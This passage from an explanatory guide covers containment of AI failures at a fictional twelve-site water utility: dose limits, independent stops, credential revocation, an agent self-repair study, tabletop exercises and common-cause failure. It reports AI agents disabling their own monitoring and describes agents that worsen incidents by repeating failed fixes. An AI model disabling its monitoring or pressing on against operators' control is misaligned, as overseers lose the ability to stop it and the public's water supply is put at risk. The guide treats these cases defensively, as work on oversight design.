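A limit on the rate of change gives staff more time but also delays correct decisions. If the controller lets the dose change by only 2 milligrams per litre every five minutes, a faulty jump from 30 to 55 takes about an hour. But if a storm muddies the river and the works needs 50, the right dose arrives 50 minutes late.

Limits can also hide a failure. If the AI requests a dose of 300 and the controller caps it at 60, the pump looks normal while delivering twice the correct dose, so hitting a limit should always raise an alarm. The monitor should also check the dose the AI requested. In the earlier example, the 25% alarm would sound about 15 minutes late if the monitor instead checked the dose after the controller had slowed the change.

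Refusing an action means discarding the command and leaving the system unchanged. At Oldsmar, a controller with this check would have rejected 11,100 and kept the set point at 100. For agents, the check has to run outside the model. In *The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend treating a language model as an untrusted source of code and checking everything it produces before another program runs it.

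Rolling back to an earlier model helps only if the update caused the problem. If a sensor is wrong or the river has changed, the old model will make the same mistakes. The Knight Capital case suggests that the pumps should be on the fixed ratio before the rollback.

An agent's credentials are the passwords and digital keys that let it use other systems. Withdrawing them is quick and doesn't disrupt the plant, but only if the agent has its own. If it shares an engineer's login, cancelling that login locks out the engineer too. This is another reason to follow CISA's advice to log AI under a separate identity.

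Staff also need a complete list of the agent's credentials, because it can keep acting with any key they forget to revoke. CISA's *Ongoing Cyber Threats to U.S. Water and Wastewater Systems* describes a similar oversight from 2019, when a former employee of a Kansas water facility used a login that nobody had cancelled to try, unsuccessfully, to threaten the safety of its drinking water.

The agent may also be halfway through a job when it loses access. If it has taken one pump out of service but not yet started its replacement, somebody has to finish the work by hand.

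A company can isolate its systems in steps. Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD's ACSC (2026), describes a fictional electricity company that first blocks home workers' access to the plant's systems, then blocks remote access from its own offices. Next, it cuts all links between office and plant, then the less important links between plant networks, and finally isolates the most vital systems completely. The agency wants companies to set the trigger for each step in advance. It doesn't say that the steps should be automated, and the later ones are poorly suited to automation.

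Shutdown protects people best, but it also costs the most when the alarm is false. *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), from the refining trade magazine PTQ, describes how engineers used a simulation to design a delayed trip for a refinery's steam plant. After a mild failure, the control system has a set time to recover before the plant shuts down. Northmere could add a similar delay for small dips in chlorine if its engineers showed that the dips were harmless.

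### Keeping the stop independent

An automatic stop is useful only if it still works when the AI, the network or the vendor has failed. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its AI agents had interfered with their own monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). A stop that the AI can access is therefore unreliable, whatever the AI's reason for changing it.

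The AI should not supply the evidence that it is working properly, either. Some systems send a regular signal, called a heartbeat, to show that they are running. A heartbeat from Northmere's AI would prove only that the software was on, and it could continue while every dose was wrong. The monitor should send the signal instead, after it has checked the dose.

A command to stop can't arrive over a broken network connection, so engineers often make the stop happen when a signal disappears. Northmere's monitor could send a small current that holds a relay in the AI position. If the monitor loses power or someone cuts the cable, the relay springs back and the pumps change to the fixed ratio. With this design, any loose wire causes a false stop, which is acceptable when the fallback is mild but would make it a bad way to cut the fuel to a cement kiln.

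Less obvious connections can also make the stop fail. ASD's ACSC lists services that plants often share with the office, including login systems, clocks, data storage and the directory that tells computers how to find each other. If Northmere's operators log in through a server at head office, cutting the cable there might lock them out of their control screens. ASD's ACSC counts two networks as physically separate only if they share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or servers. It also says systems outside the critical network should not be able to control backup generators.

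A vendor may be hard to reach during a failure, especially if its own update caused the problem and its other customers are calling too. An "off" button on the vendor's web page only sends a request to the vendor's computers, so it will do nothing if they are down. Northmere's engineers can test its independence by disconnecting the works from the internet and from head office, giving the monitor a false dose reading, and timing how long the pumps take to change over.

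### A system in which agents contain their own mistakes

*AIR*, the February 2026 paper, tests a very different design in which the containment system runs inside a language-model agent and the agent checks its own work.

Developers write rules for the system in a simple language, and each rule has three parts. The trigger is the use of a particular tool, such as the program that runs the agent's code. The check is a description of an incident in ordinary English, and the remedy is what to do about it. One rule in the paper applies whenever the agent runs Python code, and checks whether a copy of a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder. If so, the agent must delete the copy and make sure that no other sensitive files are exposed.

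The system works in a loop:

1. The agent makes a plan and uses a tool.
2. The system finds the rules whose trigger matches that tool.
3. The agent inspects its surroundings and recent steps, and decides whether any of those checks describes what has just happened.
4. If one does, the agent carries out the remedy and abandons its original task.
5. The agent then writes a new rule, called a guardrail, which blocks similar plans in future before it acts on them.

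The researchers tested the system with OpenAI's GPT-5, by now an old model, on three kinds of agent. One wrote and ran code, one controlled a simulated household robot and one used a web browser. The tasks came from existing collections of risky requests, such as pouring coffee on a television or opening a phishing email. The researchers excluded the many attempts that ended without an incident because the agent refused or failed. The totals below are sums of the paper's results for each type of risk.

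| | Code | Household robot | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 750 | 250 | 210 |
| Incidents | 567 | 143 | 47 |
| Detected | 542 (96%) | 143 (100%) | 44 (94%) |
| Contained and repaired | All 122 that the researchers counted as repairable | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
| Average time to check | 6.9 seconds | 8.6 seconds | 11.7 seconds |
| Average time to respond | 10.5 seconds | 22.2 seconds | 25.9 seconds |

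Checking and responding together took between 17 and 38 seconds on average. That is fast enough for a waterworks but too slow to stop a robot arm about to hit someone. The checks also made safe tasks take 44% longer for the robot and 40% longer for the browser agent.

The system raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, although the browser agent completed only 8 of its 35. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 3.5%. At that rate, an agent that did 30 tasks a day would abandon about one a day on average because of a false alarm.

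Like the surgical teams with checklists, the agents did better with written remedies. When the researchers removed the remedies and left the agents to work out their own responses, the robot agent's success rate fell from 92% to 81% and the browser agent's from 98% to 77%. Responses also took about 30% longer. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the results are weak evidence of how the agents would handle unfamiliar incidents. Rules that GPT-5 wrote detected 85% to 96% of incidents, but some required impossible actions, such as restoring a deleted file.

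The guardrails also worked well on repeated tasks. The researchers ran 100 coding tasks three times, and incidents fell from 54 to 6 to 0. The robot's incidents fell from 67 to 5 to 2. Because each round used the same tasks, these results show that the agents stopped repeating their mistakes, but they are weaker evidence that the agents would avoid new ones.

The most serious limitation for industry is that the system checks for an incident only after the agent has acted. In 18 of the 25 types of coding risk, the researchers did not score repairs because the harm was irreversible, for example when the agent had posted a private file online. Those types accounted for 78% of the coding incidents. A guardrail can block the same action next time, but an action such as adding too much of a chemical to a town's water needs to be limited or refused before it happens at all.

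The system also cannot serve as an independent stop, because the same agent makes the mistake, decides whether it was a mistake and repairs it. A fault in the agent's reasoning can therefore affect all three steps. The researchers acknowledge this dependence and suggest that the agent refer doubtful cases to a person. At Northmere, such a system could clean up small errors in scheduling or paperwork, but it could not replace the monitor.

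### How automation can make things worse

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, responds to a proposal by the software developer Boris Tane to make AI agents the first responders when online services fail. The agents would investigate, fix what they could and call a person only when they got stuck. Hochstein expects this to work in many cases, because a controller has to be complex to deal with many different situations, and AI agents are complex enough.

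The same complexity is dangerous when the agents meet a problem they can't solve. Hochstein fears that they will try anyway and make it worse before a person gets involved. People would then have to understand both the original fault, which was already too hard for the agents, and everything the agents had done since. They might even have to work against agents that kept repeating a failed fix.

Hochstein's forecast is about software companies and includes no data on how often this might happen, but the mechanism is plausible for a plant. If an agent at Northmere reacted to low chlorine by changing the dose, the flow and the alarm settings in turn, an operator who arrived 20 minutes later would find the plant in a state that the runbook didn't cover.

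Containment automation can be much simpler than an AI agent, which helps, but one of Hochstein's own examples shows that simple automation can still cause harm. The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. In two crashes that killed 346 people, in 2018 and 2019, that sensor was wrong, and the function kept pushing the nose down after the pilots had corrected it. The function followed a fairly simple rule, but it relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manual.

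Automated shutdown can also cause outages when nothing is wrong. Northmere's monitor raises about 44 false alarms a year. If each one shut down a works, customers would depend on stored water that often, and a false alarm that stopped many works at once could do far more harm.

Isolating a network can also leave operators unable to see the process they are trying to protect. ASD's ACSC warns that isolation interrupts communication between systems, forces staff to work manually and reduces what people outside can see. At Northmere, head office would be unable to compare the twelve works. If the control screens depended on a server elsewhere, operators at the works would lose their view of the process too.

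The process itself may continue normally. OT Security Notes' *Containment Strategies* (2026), a set of teaching notes, points out that a local controller can often run without its operator screen, and advises isolating infected computers while keeping the connections between controllers and equipment. CISA reports that after ransomware hit the supervisory computer at a wastewater facility in Maine in July 2021, staff ran the treatment with local controls and inspected the equipment more often until they had restored the computer. That works if there are enough people on site to make the rounds. A company that had cut its night shift because everything could be monitored on screens would struggle to do this.

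### Choosing what to automate

These objections are strongest against automation that takes many steps or makes changes that are hard to reverse. Northmere can avoid most of the danger by automating only the first step. In the coagulant example, the machine switches the pumps to the fixed ratio, closes the outlet valve, sounds a loud alarm and does nothing more. When the operator arrives, the works is in a condition the runbook describes, with hours of stored water and no half-finished repairs.

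The automatic action should also be easy to reverse. Northmere could let the operator undo it if a jar test and a chlorine test both show that the water is fine. The full return tests would then apply only to stops that the operator had confirmed or couldn't explain. Without this rule, each false alarm would cost about 20,000, and managers would soon want to disconnect the system.

Equipment that rarely operates can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose the relay that changes the pumps over has a 5% chance each year of failing unnoticed. After ten years without a test, there is a 40% chance that it won't work when Northmere needs it (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If staff test it every month and repair any fault, that chance averages about 0.2%. ASD's ACSC recommends testing isolation periodically by disconnecting all the vital systems together, because a test of only some of them may miss a hidden connection.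 It also tells companies to keep a printed copy of the plan.

Dose limits, refusals of forbidden actions and the change to the fixed ratio all suit automation because they respond to something a machine can measure, do little harm if the alarm is false, and are quick to reverse. Suspending an agent's credentials usually does too, unless the agent is controlling something that needs constant attention. The outlet valve can close automatically when the storage tank is full. When the tank is nearly empty, the valve should close automatically only if the water is clearly dangerous, and an operator should decide the doubtful cases.

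A person should normally decide whether to isolate a plant's network completely, because the effects are hard to predict and staff need to be in place before they lose their screens. A person should normally also decide whether to return to an earlier model, because that requires some idea of what went wrong. Meanwhile, a company could let an AI agent collect logs and draft the incident record, since a mistake in those tasks would not change the industrial process.

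Only the two people who sign the return tests should restart the AI, because the readings will look normal while the fixed ratio is in use, whether or not anyone has repaired the AI.

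## Tabletop exercises and what they show

Northmere now has a runbook, some automatic stops and a rule about who may restart the AI, but its staff have never tried them together. The easiest way to start is a tabletop exercise, a discussion in which the people who would respond talk through an invented incident. In two hours, ten people in a meeting room can discover that a telephone number is out of date or that two managers each expect the other to decide, but they can't find out whether the dosing switch works.

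### Kinds of exercise

*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed health staff who had responded to terrorist attacks in Britain in 2017. Nearly all of them had responded to the Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people. The paper separates exercises in which people talk from exercises in which people act. The table follows its definitions and adds fault injection, a practice from software engineering.

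| Kind | What people do | Example at Northmere |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Describe in a discussion what they would do | Operators and managers talk through a drifting dose |
| Drill | Carry out one task, usually within one organisation | An operator turns the dosing switch and checks the pumps |
| Functional exercise | Command and coordinate in real time from their usual posts | Head office directs four works by telephone, but no pump changes |
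| Full-scale exercise | Carry out the whole response, usually with other organisations | Four works run on the fixed ratio for a day, and the regulator and vendor take part |
| Fault injection | Put a real fault into a running system and see what happens | An engineer gives the monitor a false dose reading |

Some software companies test their live services by deliberately causing faults, for example by switching off servers at random during working hours. A water company has to be more careful and run such tests with a full storage tank and an engineer at the control panel.

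Tabletops are cheaper than the other exercises, and they also let the facilitator skip ahead. A group can work through six days of slow drift in an afternoon, while a functional exercise would take the full six days.

Organizations usually run the more expensive kinds of exercise less often. At the time of the Manchester study, English hospitals had to test their communications every six months, hold a tabletop exercise every year, and hold a live exercise and a command-post exercise every three years.

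### How to run one

The organiser starts with an objective that an observer could mark as met or not met, such as "The operator switches to the fixed ratio without asking permission" rather than "Raise awareness of AI risk". Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 13 studies in *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* and found that people use the word "tabletop" for different activities. In some, participants practise a fixed rule. In others, they practise team decisions or test how organisations work together. Each purpose needs its own participants and measure of success, so a two-hour session should have one main purpose.

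The participants should be the people who would respond to a real incident. For Northmere that means at least two operators, one of them from the night shift, as well as the duty engineer, a process engineer, a site manager, someone from IT and whoever calls the regulator. Companies often leave out the engineers because IT departments organise the exercise. SANS, a cyber-security training company, warns that an incident can look contained on every computer while set points are still changing in the plant. It also reports that organisations whose engineers and operators join or lead these exercises are almost twice as likely to show real readiness. That figure doesn't show that including them caused the readiness, because well-run companies probably both invite their engineers and prepare better in other ways, and SANS sells courses on the subject. The warning about set points is still a convincing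 reason to include engineers.

The scenario comes next, and the organiser keeps it secret from the participants. It advances through injects, which Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues (2024), in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises*, define as pre-scripted messages such as an email or a news article. They describe exercises that deliberately overload people with information to imitate an emergency, whereas Skryabina and colleagues describe tabletops as low-pressure. Either approach can be right, because a group reading a new runbook for the first time needs a slow pace, while one that knows it well will learn more from too many messages.

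During the discussion, the facilitator mostly asks questions. If an operator says "we'd switch to the ratio", the facilitator asks who would do it, from where, and how they would know it had worked. The hard part is keeping quiet when the group goes wrong. One paper that Vykopal and colleagues reviewed sorted facilitators' mistakes into stepping in when they shouldn't and failing to step in when they should. A second person should take notes, because the facilitator can't do that while running the session.

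The group reviews the exercise before anyone leaves the room, while people still remember what confused them. The organiser then writes down an action to close each gap, with one owner and a due date.

Organisations often don't fix the problems their exercises reveal. In May 2016, a large counter-terrorism exercise in Manchester showed that the police officer coordinating the first response could be overwhelmed and fail to keep the other emergency services informed. The public inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing found that the police had not fixed the problem, and it happened again on the night of the attack a year later.

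### A two-hour exercise for Northmere

In this scenario, a faulty update from the vendor adds about 3 milligrams per litre to every coagulant dose. The vendor installed it at one works six days ago and at three more works three days ago. Only the facilitator knows this. All doses below are in milligrams per litre.

| Minute | Scenario time | What the facilitator reveals | What the note-taker watches for |
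|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | The rules: participants may use only the documents and telephone numbers they would really have | |
| 10 | Tuesday, 14:00 | The cumulative chart for Works 3 has raised an alarm. The AI has averaged 33 for six days, and the formula gives 30. Chlorine is normal. | Who receives this alarm, and whether it starts the runbook |
| 25 | 14:30 | A jar test at Works 3 shows that 30 settles best | Whether the operator switches to the ratio without asking |
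| 40 | 15:15 | The charts for Works 5, 8 and 11 stand at 6. The alarm level is 10. | Whether anybody had asked to see them, and who may stop the AI there |
| 55 | 15:40 | The vendor's emergency line plays a recorded message, and its status page reports no problems | Whether the group carries on without the vendor and saves its own data |
| 70 | 17:00 | Someone finds an old email. The other eight works will get the same update at midnight. | Who decides what to do about them |
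| 90 | | The discussion stops and the review begins | |

At minute 40, no alarm has sounded at the three other works, so a group that responds only to alarms will do nothing. The facilitator should hold back the readings at first to see whether anyone asks for them. Without a fault, the chart for any one works is at 6 or higher about 3% of the time. If the works varied independently, at least three of the other eleven would reach that level together on about one day in 300. Wet weather could raise several rivers' charts at once, so the true rate is higher, but three high readings on a dry afternoon are a good reason to turn three more switches.

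The vendor's silence matters less than the group will probably expect. Northmere can move its pumps to the fixed ratio and export its own inputs and set points without help. It can't stop the midnight update or make sure that the vendor keeps a copy of the faulty model.

In the last inject, participants must decide whether to take the other eight works off the AI before midnight or wait for the vendor to call back. A dose of 33 instead of 30 causes little harm, so some people will want to wait. But nobody in the room knows why the error is 3, or whether it would still be 3 after a storm. Taking the eight works off the AI would cost about 160,000, which is worthwhile, on the earlier figures, if each works has more than a 1% chance of a serious fault. It would also put all twelve works on the fixed ratio on the same night, and somebody should ask whether Northmere has the staff for that.

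Suppose the review turns up four gaps. Northmere might record them like this.

| Gap | Action | Owner | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chart's alarm goes to one engineer's inbox, and the runbook doesn't mention it | Send the alarm to the control room and add it to the runbook's triggers | Process engineer | 14 days |
| The duty engineer wasn't sure of being allowed to stop the AI at several works | Put that authority in writing | Head of operations | 7 days |
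| The vendor has only one emergency number | Add a second number and a named manager to the contract | Purchasing manager | 60 days |
| Nobody had acted on the email about the update | Require the duty engineer's agreement before each update | Head of operations | 30 days |

The first gap resembles Knight Capital's 97 unread emails. Tabletop exercises work well for finding this kind of gap, because the company only had to ask who receives the message. The next exercise should begin by checking that the owners have completed all four actions.

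### Exercises across whole industries

The US government held its first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents on 13 June 2024. In the four-hour exercise, more than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies worked through a cyber-security incident that involved an AI-enabled system, according to *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), a notice from WaterISAC, the water sector's security-information centre. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes a second exercise, held later that year, that tested a draft playbook with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their operations.

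CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025. It covers the voluntary sharing of information about AI security incidents, including what a company should tell the agency and what the agency will do with it. That reflects the exercises' objectives, which were mostly about communication between organisations. The playbook would help a company that discovers tampering with its model, but would be of little use to an operator with a drifting dose and no sign of an intruder. CISA has also published the scenarios from both exercises, which a utility could adapt.

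The North American power industry has rehearsed for longer and on a much larger scale. Its exercise, GridEx, has taken place every two years since November 2011, and utilities across the continent take part from their own sites, according to SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page*. NERC, the body that sets reliability standards for the grid, runs the exercise through its information-sharing centre. The 2023 exercise had more than 15,000 participants from about 250 organisations, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*.

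The latest exercise, GridEx VIII, ran on 18 and 19 November 2025, with a tabletop for executives on the 20th. More than 370 organisations took part, 48% more than in 2023, according to APPA (2025), the association of US public power utilities. MRO, a regional grid-reliability body, reports in its article *GridEx VIII* (2025) that participation by small and medium utilities rose by 70%, and that utilities without enough staff for a large exercise can use the materials afterwards.

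The GridEx VIII scenario was a coordinated attack by a hostile state. RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026) mentions a sporting event, drones and military threats. NERC released its report on 2 March 2026, with recommendations from both the two-day exercise and the executives' tabletop (APPA, 2026). SkySafe's *5 takeaways from GridEx VIII* lists as one finding that government and industry need to coordinate better when unidentified drones appear near grid sites. It also recommends drone detection, which SkySafe sells.

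The recommendations from the 2023 exercise are closer to the problems of an AI failure. According to APPA's summary, they included better ways to send critical data between control centres and a look at alternative technology for voice calls. Northmere would depend on both data links and voice calls if four works had to report to one duty engineer. GridEx can expose a weak telephone link because its participants are far apart, while people sitting round one table have no reason to notice it. Its scenarios start with an attacker, so a utility that wants to rehearse an error in its own forecasting model has to add that itself. It can do so, since participants in 2023 adapted the common scenario to their own systems.

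Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported for Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through how the public and politicians might react to a catastrophic AI event. The executives thought the most likely event was a cyber-attack that cut off banking, internet access, or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

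According to Curi, the planning focuses on educating members of Congress so that the companies can influence the laws that would follow. The rehearsals start after containment has failed, and they aren't evidence that a water company's AI supplier has practised restoring the water supply.

### Whether exercises work

The Manchester study is a rare account of what happened when a real emergency followed soon after an exercise. On 22 March 2017, 108 health staff attended a tabletop exercise involving 400 imaginary casualties, based on a new plan for sharing patients between hospitals. A week later, others practised the plan in real time with 187 imaginary casualties. The health service used the plan after the bombing on 22 May.

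Skryabina and colleagues later asked responders whether the exercises had made a difference. Of the 28 who had attended the real-time exercise, 24 (86%) said yes, compared with 5 of the 13 (38%) who had attended the tabletop. Eight people had attended both and are counted in both groups. Of the five who had attended only the tabletop, two said it had helped.

People who had taken part in an exercise felt better trained than those who hadn't, but the two groups rated their own performance on the night almost equally. A survey of 86 volunteers about their own work is too weak to support the paper's claim of strong objective evidence that exercises improved the response. The interviews are more persuasive because they are specific. One responder had learned in the exercise to keep operating-theatre space free for head injuries, did so that night, and believed it saved lives.

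The real-time exercise was also a simulation, in which staff sorted and moved imaginary patients. Its advantage may have come from doing the job under time pressure, which doesn't require real ambulances. In *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)*, Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues (2025) reviewed exercises of this type and concluded that they can produce many of the same learning benefits as full-scale ones at much lower cost. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the Manchester study, so their opinion is not quite independent. If they are right, Northmere could get much of the benefit by keeping operators at their own panels, giving them printed readings every five minutes and timing them.

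Most other studies stop measuring when the exercise ends. Of the 13 that Prashanth and colleagues found, ten recorded what participants thought of the exercise, ten tested or asked about what they had learned, and eight scored their performance during it. Two looked at behaviour at work afterwards and three at results for the organisation. One of the two on behaviour is the Manchester study, for which the review lists the scenario from the real-time exercise, so there is very little evidence that tabletops by themselves change what people do later. The only randomised trial, with 83 paramedic students in Thailand, tested them again after one week.

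Public health has more studies, but they are weaker. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found 15, only six of which gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria. Many consisted of the organisers' reflections. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie ran the largest set of exercises, 31 tabletops with American health departments, but their paper, *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (2007), still relied on participants' self-assessments and on reports written afterwards. In a review of research on emergency services, Carlström describes the belief that exercises make people better prepared as a widespread assumption, and cites a 2004 study by Perry that found rather limited effects.

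Research on cyber-security tabletops is no better. Vykopal and colleagues screened 140 papers and found 14 on tabletops for IT or plant systems. Six of the 14 evaluated the exercise, and none of the six reported using a specific research method.

In *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026) followed 23 teams, mostly of students, who had about 90 minutes to complete up to 18 tasks in response to a simulated attack. Teams did worse on a task when their emails showed a different level of thinking from the one it required, such as asking for a routine fact when they needed to make a judgement. Each step of mismatch cut the odds of success by about a third, although mismatch explained little of the overall variation. A statistical model that used the text of the messages and the activity logs predicted success better. Given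 one task that a team completed and one that a team didn't, it identified the completed one about 80% of the time.

An organiser can learn a lot by recording what people write and do, and should rely less on a satisfaction form. But every team in the study took part in the exercise, so the study had no comparison group and can't show that the exercise made anyone better at handling a real attack.

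Northmere could run a better test than most of these at little expense. It could choose six works at random to hold the tabletop first. A month later, it would give all twelve an unannounced drill and time how long each operator took from the alarm to a confirmed change at the pumps. The other six works would then hold their tabletop. With only twelve works, the test would detect only a large effect. But if the six that had rehearsed were the six fastest, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 924.

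### Scenarios that persuade and plans that reassure

*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026), a response to the Axios report, argues that such scenarios are a form of persuasion in which somebody invents a catastrophe, the press treats serious people's worry as evidence of the danger, and the inventor offers a policy. The research organisation RAND turned "the day after" into a planning method in the 1990s, and American cyber-security policy has used similar stories ever since. A 1996 RAND study imagined devastating Iranian cyber-attacks on the United States and Iran's neighbours. Lawson observes that the United States is now at war with Iran, and that cyber-attacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses.

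Lawson is criticizing war games used for lobbying, and a water company has no reason to use its exercises to frighten Congress. Lawson also accepts that planning is worthwhile and that some researchers are making war games more systematic. But part of the criticism does apply to plants, because whoever writes the scenario decides what goes wrong and will tend to choose a failure they already believe in. Northmere's exercise has this weakness. The company worries about drift, so it bought a chart to detect it, then wrote a scenario in which the chart works and the fixed ratio corrects the problem.

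Northmere could ask an outsider to choose the fault, or copy one from an accident at another company. A paper reviewed by Vykopal and colleagues suggests building exercises around unsolved problems that participants bring. A night operator might ask what happens if the flow meter fails during an AI failure, which the fixed ratio does not handle well. Managers should also not use the scenario to estimate risk, because discussing a failure for two hours makes it feel more likely but gives no evidence of how often it happens.

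In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that organisations facing unfamiliar disasters often write "fantasy documents", plans meant to convince regulators, the public and sometimes the organisation itself that it has the danger under control. One of his cases was oil spills. When the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, the local oil industry's plan promised equipment at a spill within about five hours. The equipment took more than twice as long to arrive, partly because the response barge had no equipment on board and was waiting for repairs.

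A tabletop exercise can add to a false impression that a company is prepared. The company can truthfully tell its regulator and insurer that it has rehearsed an AI failure, and nobody asks what the rehearsal found. A manager who wants to make that claim in the annual report has a reason to prefer an easy scenario.

The Manchester hospitals are a reasonable counterexample to Clarke's argument, since their plan was also new and also covered an event most of the staff had never seen. They had checked whether each hospital could take the number of patients the plan assigned to it, and had fixed some problems before the attack. Plans for rare events can therefore work if people test the claims in them. According to Northmere's runbook, an operator can switch to the ratio within five minutes and an engineer will answer the telephone at night. Either claim could be false, so the company should test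 both. If three exercises in a row lead to no changes in the runbook, the scenarios are probably too easy.

### What a tabletop cannot reveal

In a discussion, participants assume that everything works unless the facilitator says otherwise. Skryabina and colleagues note that exercises in which people act under pressure have exposed many errors that discussions and normal practice had missed. The table gives some examples for Northmere.

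| What a participant says | What might really happen | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| "I turn the switch to RATIO." | The relay has stuck, and the pumps keep following the AI | Test the relay every month |
| "I call the duty engineer." | The engineer's telephone is on silent | Make one unannounced night call a month and time the answer |
| "I do a jar test." | It takes 40 minutes, because the operator last did one two years ago | Time every operator, on a day when the river is muddy |
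| "The vendor saves the model." | The support desk has no idea how | Ask for a saved copy on an ordinary day |
| "I'd see that the sensor was wrong." | The operator believes the screen | Falsify one reading in a supervised session |

Delays are the easiest thing to underestimate in a tabletop exercise. The operator at the table responds as soon as the facilitator reads out the alarm, but at night the same operator may be checking a filter four minutes' walk from the dosing panel, which leaves one minute of the five that the runbook allows. A monthly test call at night takes little effort and finds problems fairly quickly. If the duty engineer would miss one night call in five, there is a 93% chance that at least one of twelve calls will go unanswered (1 − 0.8¹²).

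Loss of skill is harder to see because people can describe a task long after they can no longer do it well. The airline pilots in Casner and colleagues' simulator study could presumably have explained that a pilot who doubts one altimeter should check the others, and they would all have got full marks for it in a tabletop exercise. But when an altimeter lagged in the simulator, five of the 16 didn't check the others. Northmere will learn more about its operators' skill from the days when they run the works on the fixed ratio.

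People also forget what they learn in an exercise. One Manchester responder panicked for the first couple of minutes, then found the printed action card and worked through it, and later wondered whether they would have done the same six months after the training instead of two. SANS recommends that industrial sites run a tabletop every three months, and says a quarter of facilities do. At that rate, Northmere would need more than seven years to include each of its 60 operators once, because a session has room for only two. It should also hold 20-minute sessions at each works, in which the shift walks to the panel with the runbook and points at the switch.

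## Why many sites can fail for the same reason

Most of Northmere's preparation so far deals with one works at a time, and the alarm calculations treated faults at different works as unrelated. But all twelve works share a vendor, a model and a cloud service, so their failures are likely to be correlated, meaning they occur together more often than independent failures would.

### Common causes, cascades and coincidences

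In a common-cause failure, a single cause makes several sites fail. For example, a faulty update could raise the coagulant dose at all twelve works.

In a cascade, each failure causes the next. If Works 3 closed its outlet valve, Works 4 might have to treat more water to keep up the supply. The extra flow could push dirt through Works 4's filters, even though nothing was wrong with its AI.

Faults at different works are a coincidence when nothing links them, such as when a sensor drifts at Works 2 on the day a pump wears out at Works 9. If each works has a dangerous fault on 1 day in 1,000 and the faults are unrelated, two or more works will have one on the same day about once in 42 years, and three or more about once in 12,500 years.

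The distinction affects what staff should do. After a common-cause failure, they need to check every site that shares the cause, including those that still seem fine. To stop a cascade, they have to reduce the strain on the next site in line. After a coincidence, they can repair each fault separately.

Rausand and Lundteigen write in their lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, that engineers have never agreed on a single definition of common-cause failure. The 1980 definition they consider perhaps the most comprehensive excludes cascades and requires the failures to occur within a critical period, such as the time a plane is in the air. The period matters for Northmere too, because the same few engineers could deal with each failure in turn if a design flaw disabled one of its twelve sites a month, but not if it disabled all twelve in an afternoon.

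Some cases are hard to classify. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) describes emergency valves at an oil and gas facility that closed too slowly during a fire. The valves all drew power from one hydraulic unit, which probably still had air in its lines after a recent overhaul. Strictly speaking, one shared part had failed, and analysts would ideally model it separately. The vendor's cloud service is also a shared part, but an outage would give Northmere's staff twelve problems at once. It therefore makes sense to plan for an outage as a common cause.

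### What couples the sites

A common-cause failure needs a root cause and a coupling factor, the shared property that exposes several sites to that cause. Hauge and colleagues give the example of one operator who calibrates all the level sensors on a tank. If the operator uses the wrong method, every sensor will be wrong. The mistake is the root cause, and the coupling factor is that the same person did all the work. A coupling factor does no harm by itself, so it is easy to overlook.

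| What the works share | How one cause could reach several of them | Which works might escape |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | The training data contained no very cold water, so every copy chooses a poor dose in a hard winter | Those whose water stays warmer |
| The same update | A misplaced decimal changes the dose wherever the vendor installs it | Those still on the old version |
| The same cloud service | An outage stops all new set points | None |
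| The same unusual input | A storm makes several rivers muddier than anything in the training data | Those on other rivers |
| The same vendor staff | A technician enters a flow in the wrong units when setting up each works | Those that somebody else set up |
| The same monitor | An error in the formula hides the same fault everywhere, or raises false alarms everywhere | Those where staff happen to test the water by hand |

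These factors can also combine. Bad weather does most of its harm when a model's training data lacked similar conditions, and that gap in the data does no harm until those conditions occur. Robotaxis in the same city can fail together for similar reasons, since they may all run the same software and be affected by the same power cut.

Northmere's twelve works also share a fallback. The same engineers set the chlorine ratio of 2.2 at all of them, and every control panel has a copy of the same runbook. If the runbook's coagulant dose for very muddy water is too low, every works that switches from the AI to the runbook during a flood will use too little coagulant.

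### The beta-factor model

The most widely used way to put a number on shared failure is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It starts with the failure rate of one component, here the rate of dangerous AI faults at one works, and splits it into two parts:

failure rate (λ) = independent part + shared part

The beta factor (β) is the fraction of a site's total failure rate (λ) that comes from failures shared with other sites. The shared failure rate is therefore βλ, and the independent rate is (1 − β)λ. If a site has 100 faults over its lifetime and 10 of them also occur at the other sites, β is 0.1.

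The model assumes that a shared fault strikes every works. All twelve can then fail on the same day either because of one shared fault or because of twelve separate ones:

chance that all twelve fail on one day ≈ βλ + [(1 − β)λ]¹²

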